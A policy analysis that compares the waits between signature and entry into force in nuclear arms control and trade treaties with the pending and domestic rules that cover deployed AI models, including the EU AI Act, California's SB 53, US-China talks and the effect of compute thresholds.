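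The moratoriums are less secure than the network. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries, although his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026, Bondarev noted, the treaty was still stalled and China was waiting for the United States to ratify first. The United States carried out more than 1,000 tests before stopping in 1992 and can maintain its warheads with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, so it has lost relatively little by not testing. China tested only 45 times and might learn more from new explosions.

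### Conventional forces in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Its parties applied it provisionally from July 1992, almost four months before it entered into force. The treaty set limits for two groups of states, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and some of its members later joined NATO.

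At a summit in Istanbul in November 1999, the parties signed an adapted treaty that replaced the group limits with limits for each country. All 30 had to ratify it. At the same summit Russia promised to withdraw troops and equipment from Georgia and Moldova, and NATO governments refused to ratify until it did. Russia closed most of its bases in Georgia but kept troops in Moldova. Only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine approved the adapted treaty, and it never entered into force.

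The original treaty continued to apply in the meantime, and its inspections and annual data exchanges worked as a fallback for eight years. But Russia disliked the old treaty's limits on where it could station forces within its own territory. The Baltic states, which joined NATO in 2004, were not covered and could join only once the adapted treaty was in force.

In December 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty and stopped allowing inspections of its forces and exchanging detailed data. NATO members kept providing information to Russia until 2011. Russia formally withdrew in November 2023, and the NATO parties then suspended the treaty.

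NATO's condition worked much like the Duma's demand that the United States ratify the ABM agreements. Each side tried to use ratification as leverage in a separate dispute, and neither succeeded. Being able to fall back on the old treaty gave the two sides more time, but that treaty suited NATO better than Russia, so Russia could put pressure on NATO by leaving it.

### GATT

Twenty-three governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. They expected it to become part of a larger International Trade Organization, but did not want to delay the tariff cuts they had agreed on. Eight of them, including the United States and Britain, began applying GATT provisionally on January 1, 1948, and most of the rest followed that year.

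The protocol they used required less than the full agreement. Governments had to apply the tariff cuts and the rule of equal treatment for all members in full, but most of the other trade rules only as far as their existing laws allowed. The United States, for example, could keep a law that let it tax subsidised imports without first showing that they had harmed an American industry. A government could leave on 60 days' notice.

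The Truman administration gave up on the International Trade Organization in December 1950 because Congress would not approve it. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) continued without it, and a commission created to prepare for the failed organisation served as GATT's secretariat for more than four decades. By the time the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, GATT had 128 members, and its members had cut tariffs in eight rounds of negotiations.

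GATT could last this long because its members benefited from it every year. A government that broke the rules risked losing access to foreign markets, and exporters had a strong incentive to report violations. But the exemption for existing laws also lasted until 1995, as did the ability of a country that lost a dispute to block the ruling against it. The provisional terms gave governments little reason to adopt stricter ones quickly.

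### The agreement on electronic commerce

The Agreement on Electronic Commerce, a more recent trade agreement, needs ratification, and its supporters also want to make it part of the WTO's legal system, which requires the consent of all WTO members. They failed to get that consent in 2025. On March 28, 2026, at a conference in Cameroon, they instead published the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), which contains a plan to go ahead outside that system for now.

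The agreement covers matters such as electronic signatures, electronic invoices and paperless customs forms. It enters into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The declaration had 40 participants, including China, Japan and the European Union but not the United States. The EU's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state, so acceptance by the EU and 18 others would be enough. Without the EU, the other 39 could not reach 45 unless more countries joined.

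An annex sets out how the agreement will work until the WTO adopts it. The main problem is disputes, because WTO courts can hear cases only under agreements that belong to the WTO system. The annex therefore copies the WTO's dispute rules into the agreement and gives a committee of the parties the role of the WTO's dispute body. Three arbitrators hear any appeal, so a losing country cannot block a case by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges and has been unable to function since December 2019.

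If the WTO adopts the agreement, the annex ends automatically but still governs unfinished disputes unless the members arrange something else. Because these terms are set in advance, nobody has to negotiate the handover under pressure.

The annex is part of the agreement and takes effect with it, after 45 acceptances, so it does not shorten the ratification gap. For the interim, participants have stated only that they intend to implement the agreement as soon as possible.

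### What the longer-lasting arrangements had in common

The table compares what each arrangement offered its members and what it asked of them.

| Arrangement | Shared interest | Checking | Standing body | Cost of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I after 1977 | Avoiding a race during talks | Satellites | Yes | Low |
| SALT II | Predictable limits | Satellites, hampered by encryption | Yes | Low at first, higher by 1986 |
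| 1991 reductions | Keeping warheads under control | None agreed | No | Low for many of the weapons |
| Test ban | Preventing new nuclear powers | Global network, no on-site inspections | Yes | Low for countries with many past tests |
| Adapted conventional forces treaty | Weakened as NATO grew | Inspections under the old treaty | Yes | High for Russia under the old treaty |
| GATT | Access to export markets | Complaints by trading partners | Yes | Reduced by exemptions |
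| Electronic commerce | Easier digital trade | Dispute procedure once in force | Only once in force | Probably low |

Good verification was not enough to keep countries in an agreement. Russia left the conventional forces treaty even though it had the most intrusive inspections of any arrangement in the table, while the 1991 reductions removed thousands of weapons from service with no agreed checks. Verification seems to have mattered more for how long trust lasted. Arguments about encrypted data helped to undermine SALT II, and doubts about Russian warheads have weakened confidence in the 1991 promises ever since.

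A standing body helped where governments already wanted to continue. The test-ban commission and GATT's borrowed secretariat both outlasted the plans that created them, partly because they provided something useful every year. The conventional forces treaty also had a standing body, a consultative group, but Russia stopped attending it in 2015.

Restraint probably depended more on whether each government expected to gain from it, or at least to lose little. Reagan stopped observing SALT II when it began to limit his bomber programme, and Russia suspended the conventional forces treaty after deciding that the old limits favoured NATO.

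### Would governments have shown the same restraint anyway?

Seven arrangements are too few to show which of these features mattered most, and they are not a random sample. Historians are more likely to study unratified treaties that governments observed or fought over than ones that everyone forgot. Several of the arms control cases also involve the same two governments, which had satellites, long experience of negotiating with each other and a common fear of nuclear war. Bidgood and Revill similarly warn that their three cases, all American or Soviet, limit how far their findings apply elsewhere.

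A harder problem is that governments often negotiate limits to fit their existing plans. In November 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the planned SALT II would make the Soviet Union remove about 300 missiles and bombers, while American programmes "could go forward as planned" (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Briefings on SALT Negotiations*, 1978). The final treaty allowed each side 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers, when the United States had 550 and the Soviet Union about 600. By 1986 the Soviet Union had come within a few launchers of that limit, and its missile warheads had increased from about 7,000 to more than 9,000, according to Reagan's statement. The treaty's limits allowed almost all of that growth.

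One way to tell whether a limit mattered is to look for something a government gave up because of it. The submarine Sam Rayburn is a fairly good example, since Reagan linked its dismantling to the policy of restraint. He also retired two submarines in 1986, but their reactors needed new fuel, and he said he would have kept them if refuelling had been worth the money. Counting all three as evidence of compliance would therefore overstate the limit's effect.

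The Soviet Union still had about 2,500 launchers and bombers in 1990, nearly four years after the United States broke SALT II. Moscow may never have wanted more, or it may have held back in the hope of getting START I, and the numbers fit both explanations. It is also unclear why Russian forces shrank in the gap between START I and New START, when the only remaining treaty limit on strategic weapons, the Moscow Treaty's, did not apply until the end of 2012.

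A limit can be useful even if nobody wants to exceed it, because rivals cannot see each other's plans and may build more weapons out of fear. In her contribution to Bidgood and Revill, Rabia Akhtar argues from the experience of India and Pakistan that unilateral steps can create "pockets of predictability" even when they never lead to a treaty. The SALT ceilings may have had a similar effect by giving military planners an upper bound to work with. But a government that accepts a ceiling above its own plans has not shown that it would accept one below them, and the promises that accompanied SALT II never led to the Soviet cuts.

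## Which AI agreements are pending, and what covers deployed models meanwhile?

The United States and China have the most capable AI models, but no publicly known agreement in force between them limits what those models can do, how developers train them or when they are released. Wider agreements include a Council of Europe convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, and an agreement to found a new AI organisation, which 29 countries signed in July 2026. Neither is known to contain ceilings like those in the SALT and START treaties. For now, most rules for a deployed model come from domestic law or its developer.

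### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on September 5, 2024. The convention enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

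Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification as of October 23, 2026. The European Union ratified the convention on May 15, 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. Fifteen Council members had signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but none had ratified. If the last of the four remaining ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force on April 1, 2027, more than two and a half years after it opened for signature.

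The United States signed on the first day, and China has not signed. The convention has no clause on provisional application, so its signatories have only the general duty not to defeat its object and purpose. That duty restricts them very little, because the convention bans almost nothing specific.

Once in force, the convention would require each party to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments would have to require testing where appropriate, give people a way to complain about serious harm, and consider whether to suspend or ban particular uses. These duties would apply throughout a system's life, with no exemption for systems already in use. But the convention does not cap capability or training compute, require developers to obtain a licence, or let one country inspect another's laboratories. Each party would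 report on its own progress to a conference of all the parties.

The convention's duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them, but states have more leeway with other companies. A state can either apply the same principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". According to the declarations in the Overheid.nl database, Norway chose the full obligations, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would meet its duty through its AI Act. The EU was already applying that law, so ratification probably added little to what a company offering a frontier model in Europe must do.

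The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it mostly exempts research on systems not yet available for use. It could therefore enter into force without affecting how companies train new models or how armies use deployed ones.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this organisation in 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that would promote cooperation and "global governance" on AI. The ministry's summary mentions no limits on models, no inspections and no conditions for entry into force.

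The ministry called the signatories founding members, but an international organisation usually does not legally exist until enough signatories have ratified its founding treaty.

The World AI Cooperation Organization's founding members include Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Analysts see it as a body for developing countries outside Western arrangements such as the EU's AI Act and the G7's work on AI.

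The organisation seems better suited to spreading AI than to limiting it. At a UN meeting the week before the signing, China presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, so it is unlikely to use its new organisation to restrict releases. Members might still agree on shared testing standards, and an organisation can end up doing work its founders did not plan, as the commission that became GATT's secretariat did. But the United States, which argued at the same UN meeting that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, is not a member, so no rule the organisation adopts would bind it.

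### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The governments whose agreement would matter most have gone no further than political commitments. Shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). President Trump then played down the prospect of anything more, saying that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quoted a Bloomberg report.

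The summit ended on September 25 without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. The US and Chinese governments published nearly identical statements on next steps. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a new AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's version, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs mainly in calling the technology "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

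Neither statement defines an incident, so it is unclear, for example, whether China would have to tell the United States that thieves had copied a powerful model's weights, or whether the United States would have to warn China that an American company's AI agent had broken into a Chinese network. Officials had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The 1988 US-Soviet agreement on missile launches specified much more precisely what each side had to report and when.

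Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could be useful even without limits, because governments that test models differently will find it hard to agree later about which ones are dangerous, but it would not oblige either country to act on the results.

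Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was warmer than his position in September, though on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety and make sure AI always stays under human control. Xinhua's account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel.

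The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report. The first phrase covers more, since many military decisions do not involve a major action. The understanding seems broader than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But this account comes from an American official describing a private meeting, and Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

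The United States also limits Chinese AI without China's agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. These controls may slow the training of new Chinese models and raise the cost of serving large numbers of users. They don't regulate how existing models behave or limit American companies, and the US government can change them at any time.

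### Autonomous weapons

On November 21, 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments left open whether it will be legally binding (*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, The Science Diplomat, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

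The decision therefore comes a step before signature, whereas most of the agreements described so far had been signed and were waiting to enter into force. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose parties regulate particular weapons through separate protocols and normally decide by consensus. One of those protocols, on unexploded bombs and shells, was adopted in November 2003 and entered into force three years later. If the experts finish in 2028 and governments choose a binding protocol that takes equally long, the rules would take effect in about 2031.

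Even then, the new rules would apply to a frontier model only where an armed force had built it into a weapon or used it to choose targets, and not where the same model was writing software or answering medical questions. Until such rules exist, the general law of armed conflict still requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate harm, whatever software they use.

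### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever it is based. Since August 2, 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

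Under Article 111, providers of models already on the market before that date have until August 2, 2027, to comply. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, falls into this group. For two years, European law therefore treats equally capable models differently depending on whether they were released before or after the date. The difference is temporary because the deadline applies even if the developer never releases a new version. According to the European Commission's guidelines, providers of older models will not have to retrain them to correct past steps that they can no longer undo.

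The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that many people have already downloaded.

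The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. These rules apply to the system built for that purpose, which may run on another company's general-purpose model. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). The rules, most of which were due to start in August 2026, will now start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The amendment did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model providers.

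The postponement also lets more high-risk systems qualify for an exemption. The Act exempts most of those already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in 2027 and never substantially changes it might therefore never have to meet the high-risk rules. Older general-purpose models do not get this exemption.

The Act has two further gaps that matter for frontier models. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also generally applies once a provider places a model on the market, so a company can use a model in its own laboratories for months before the duties clearly apply, even though that model may be more capable than any the public can use.

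### State laws in America and national rules in China

Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, and some states have acted instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers that train models above a compute threshold. It requires the most from those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

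SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one, so a model released before 2026 does not need a report unless the developer substantially modifies it. Developers must still report critical safety incidents involving these older models, such as a death or injury caused by the loss of control of a model. They have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

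The larger developers must also regularly summarize for the office their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. SB 53 therefore covers some models that the EU's AI Act may not yet cover, although it relies mostly on companies' own reports. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law does not require approval before release. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes broadly similar duties from January 2027.

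Federal action could undo both laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, and Congress could override them all.

China regulates deployed models through domestic rules too. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China have had to follow rules on training data, personal information and banned content. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules give officials considerable control over what the public can use, but they do not cap capability or apply to models a company uses only internally. They were written largely to control content, whereas SB 53 deals with physical catastrophe and very large financial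 losses, so a model could satisfy one government and still seriously concern the other.

### The Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks

Before most of these laws applied, the main safety commitments came from companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and others joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

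The promise not to deploy came closer to a limit on frontier models than anything Washington and Beijing have agreed since. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether its model had crossed it. The commitments were voluntary, and the governments that organised the summit did not create a body to check them. METR, a research group that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in early 2025, so the summit probably encouraged more companies to write them. The commitments have no expiry date, but since the Paris deadline passed they have mattered mainly through the frameworks that companies still use.

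Those frameworks typically list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company will add when tests show that a model has those capabilities. Under them, a company that discovers a new way to misuse its deployed chatbot can add a filter the same day, without waiting for a legislature. The company can also weaken its framework. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind.

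Companies have a real reason to keep this freedom, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. Reagan made a similar argument about observing SALT II while the Soviet Union, in his view, broke it. But this freedom also means that a company may abandon a promise just when keeping it would slow the company down.

SB 53 makes these frameworks somewhat more binding. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. It can still lower its standards, but it must publish any materially changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. These rules apply only to companies that meet the law's thresholds, which may exclude a small company or one that builds a very capable model with less computation.

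### The instruments compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026, except that the count for the Council of Europe convention dates from October 23.

| Instrument | Status | Existing models covered? | Who checks | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Pending, with one of five ratifications | Yes, once in force, but loosely for private companies | National authorities; parties report to each other | A party can leave on about three months' notice |
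| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed by 29 countries; entry into force unconfirmed | No limits on models announced | No checks announced | No exit terms announced |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Political commitment, details unpublished | No limits; incidents undefined | Nobody | Either government can stop at any time |
| Autonomous weapons rules | Drafting agreed, legal force undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Talks could fail to reach consensus |
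| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Models from before August 2, 2025 must comply by August 2, 2027 | European Commission | The EU can amend or repeal it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Mostly not, unless significantly changed | Mainly national authorities | The EU can amend or repeal it |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes for incidents; safety reports only for new or substantially modified models | State emergency office and attorney general | Repeal, a court ruling or an overriding federal law |
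| China's generative AI rules | In force | Yes, for services offered to the public | Chinese regulators | The government can change them |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary, main deadline passed | Yes, on each company's own terms | The companies themselves | A company can stop at any time |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary, partly enforceable under SB 53 | Usually | Mostly the company, sometimes outside testers | The company can revise them |

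## How far does the comparison between missiles and AI models hold?

People debating limits on frontier AI often cite nuclear arms control, either as a model or as a mistake. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works list large differences between the two technologies, but Hatz argues that the comparison can still be useful, because even a precedent that nobody could copy can warn people against a mistake. START II is mostly useful as a warning of this kind.

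### The case for the comparison

The best argument for the comparison concerns governments and has little to do with the technology. Washington and Beijing are rivals, and each worries about slowing down while the other carries on. Either could sign an agreement that its legislature then delays over an unrelated dispute. The Duma delayed START II over missile defence and the bombing of Yugoslavia, and American senators could similarly delay an AI treaty over Taiwan or chip exports. Missiles and AI models were also both in use before the rules existed.

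Unequal terms can also defeat an arms control proposal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to Hatz's summary of their 2025 study, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve the American lead. Many Duma deputies felt much the same about START II. Chinese officials might feel that way about a cap on training compute if it took effect after American companies had already trained models that exceeded it.

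Choussat and Khoja take the precedent furthest in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026). They write that American and Russian inspectors spent more than two decades counting warheads at each other's bases, so inspectors could certainly check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. They think only the political will is missing. But political will was slow to appear in the nuclear case. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War.

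### The case against

Horowitz and Kahn, two scholars of military technology, give three objections to comparing AI with nuclear weapons in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). First, AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons. Second, governments can restrict access to the plutonium or enriched uranium that a nuclear programme needs, but AI has no input that is as easy to control. Smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Third, a country's first nuclear weapon changes its position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

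Others made parts of this argument earlier. Afina and Lewis (2023) wrote in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) grants that bombs and large models both depend on scarce physical inputs, but notes that AI has nothing like the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes.

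In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone who might abuse them. She would rather use "adaptation buffers", the time between the first developers reaching a capability and its becoming widely available, to prepare defences. This matters for ratification because if a treaty takes two years to enter into force, the buffer may be over by then.

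Most of these critics are attacking non-proliferation, the effort to keep a technology from countries that lack it. START II, by contrast, was an agreement between two countries that already had the weapons. The objection about controllable inputs therefore matters less for a deal between the United States and China, at least until other countries catch up. The point about gradual value weakens the comparison more, because negotiators could ban missiles with more than one warhead, but any limit they set on rising AI capability would be partly arbitrary.

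Restricting AI models also means giving up more, because they have many uses. Scrapping an R-36M cost Russia money and reduced its deterrent, but it didn't disrupt hospitals or banks, as withdrawing an AI model could.

Horowitz and Kahn would rather learn from bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and treaties such as the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Both examples also involved a wait between signature and entry into force, so someone who rejects every nuclear analogy would still have to plan for one. The law of the sea convention opened for signature in 1982 and entered into force in 1994, and the United States has still not joined. The aviation organisation's founding convention took more than two years to enter into force, and governments ran a provisional organisation in the meantime.

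### A missile and a model, feature by feature

The comparison depends heavily on whether a model is open-weight or hosted, meaning that it runs on computers its developer controls or rents.

| Feature | R-36M | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countability | One missile to a silo | Versions and running copies change daily | Nobody knows how many copies exist |
| Visibility from outside | Satellites can see silos | Satellites can see the data centre, but not the model | Anyone can inspect the published file, but not its uses |
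| Ownership | The state | Usually a private company | Whoever has downloaded it |
| Cost of copying | A new missile needs a factory | Almost nothing for the file; running it takes chips | Almost nothing for the file; running it takes chips |
| Service life | Decades | Months to a few years | No fixed limit |
| Reversibility | Hard to replace once cut up | The developer can switch it off, and on again | Nobody can recall it |

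The R-36M and commercial AI models differ most in service life. Russia has kept some R-36M2s in service for more than 30 years. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and ended developers' access to it that July, less than five months later. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, after 16 months. GPT-4 lasted longer. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and replaced it in ChatGPT in April 2025, but developers could still use it after that.

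Retiring a model doesn't destroy it. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so a retired Claude model is more like a stored warhead than a dismantled missile. Withdrawal can also be abrupt. The takedown of an Anthropic model in June 2026 led two policy analysts to complain of an "escalation of government intervention", according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

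If a treaty listed the hosted models in use when it was signed, many would probably be out of use by the time it entered into force. New models pose the larger risk during the wait, and outsiders may not know about some of them. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts of the company's progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

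An earlier Anthropic risk report described another unreleased system, "Model 2". On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% (Zvi 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The public knows about these models because Anthropic chose to describe them. START I's data exchanges were six months apart, long enough for all three of Anthropic's internal models from August to November to fall between two exchanges.

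Open-weight models are the exception, because copies persist after the developer tries to withdraw them. In March 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had meant to share only with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies stayed in circulation. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its public copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, and other users soon posted their own copies.

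A file of weights does not wear out as an R-36M does, and people can keep improving it with further training or better software around it. It will fall behind the frontier but keep any dangerous capabilities it had when it was released. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz discusses, say this risk has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

### What a two-year wait does to a compute threshold

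Many rules for frontier AI apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, because officials can measure compute before anyone has tested the model. California's SB 53, for example, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so over time more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The researchers put 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared models built in the same way but with different amounts of compute to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributed any further improvement over time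 to better methods.

At that rate, the threshold needed to cover the same capability after *t* years is 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations. After two years it would have to be 36 times lower, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The table applies the same formula to the waits for two nuclear treaties. The last column instead uses a rate of ninefold a year, which Ho and colleagues found when they looked only at the models with the most efficient methods.

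| Time from signature to entry into force | Threshold needed at sixfold a year | Threshold needed at ninefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months (New START) | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 years and 4 months (START I) | 2.5 × 10²³ | 6.4 × 10²² |

These figures are rough. They assume that the rate stays constant and is the same for large and small training runs, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. They also assume that one number can describe a model's capability, and that the developers a treaty is meant to cover have access to the best methods.

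The sixfold estimate is based on just three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At the top of that range, the threshold would have to be 4 × 10²² after a two-year wait. The study also left out models trained on the outputs of stronger ones. This common shortcut, called distillation, might let a developer reach a given capability with even less compute.

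A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs already appears too high to cover every frontier model. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less training compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on that threshold could miss strong models, and that Anthropic had been recommending 10²⁵ since June, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of it.

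David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 100 times below what leading models use and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Sacks and Anthropic could both be right about the numbers, since the largest models may use 10²⁷ operations while most of Anthropic's models use less than a tenth of that. His worry about small developers is reasonable, and more so each time the threshold drops.

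Anthropic's disclosure also alarmed people who want treaties based on compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), an anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most such proposals, because smaller, unmonitored clusters of chips might already be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the strongest to have used more compute, and that the important question is how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. That seems right for now, but the amount needed for any given capability will keep falling.

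### What could inspectors count?

START I's inspectors counted silos, missiles and warheads. For AI, the candidates are chips, data centres, training runs and the results of capability tests.

Chips are the part of AI most like missiles, because they are physical objects and only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. Choussat and Khoja suggest requiring those companies to hand over production and sales records, and comparing the totals with what each country declares. Counting only the chips at AI companies would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably have access to less than half of the world's total. A chip count also doesn't show what the chips are being used for.

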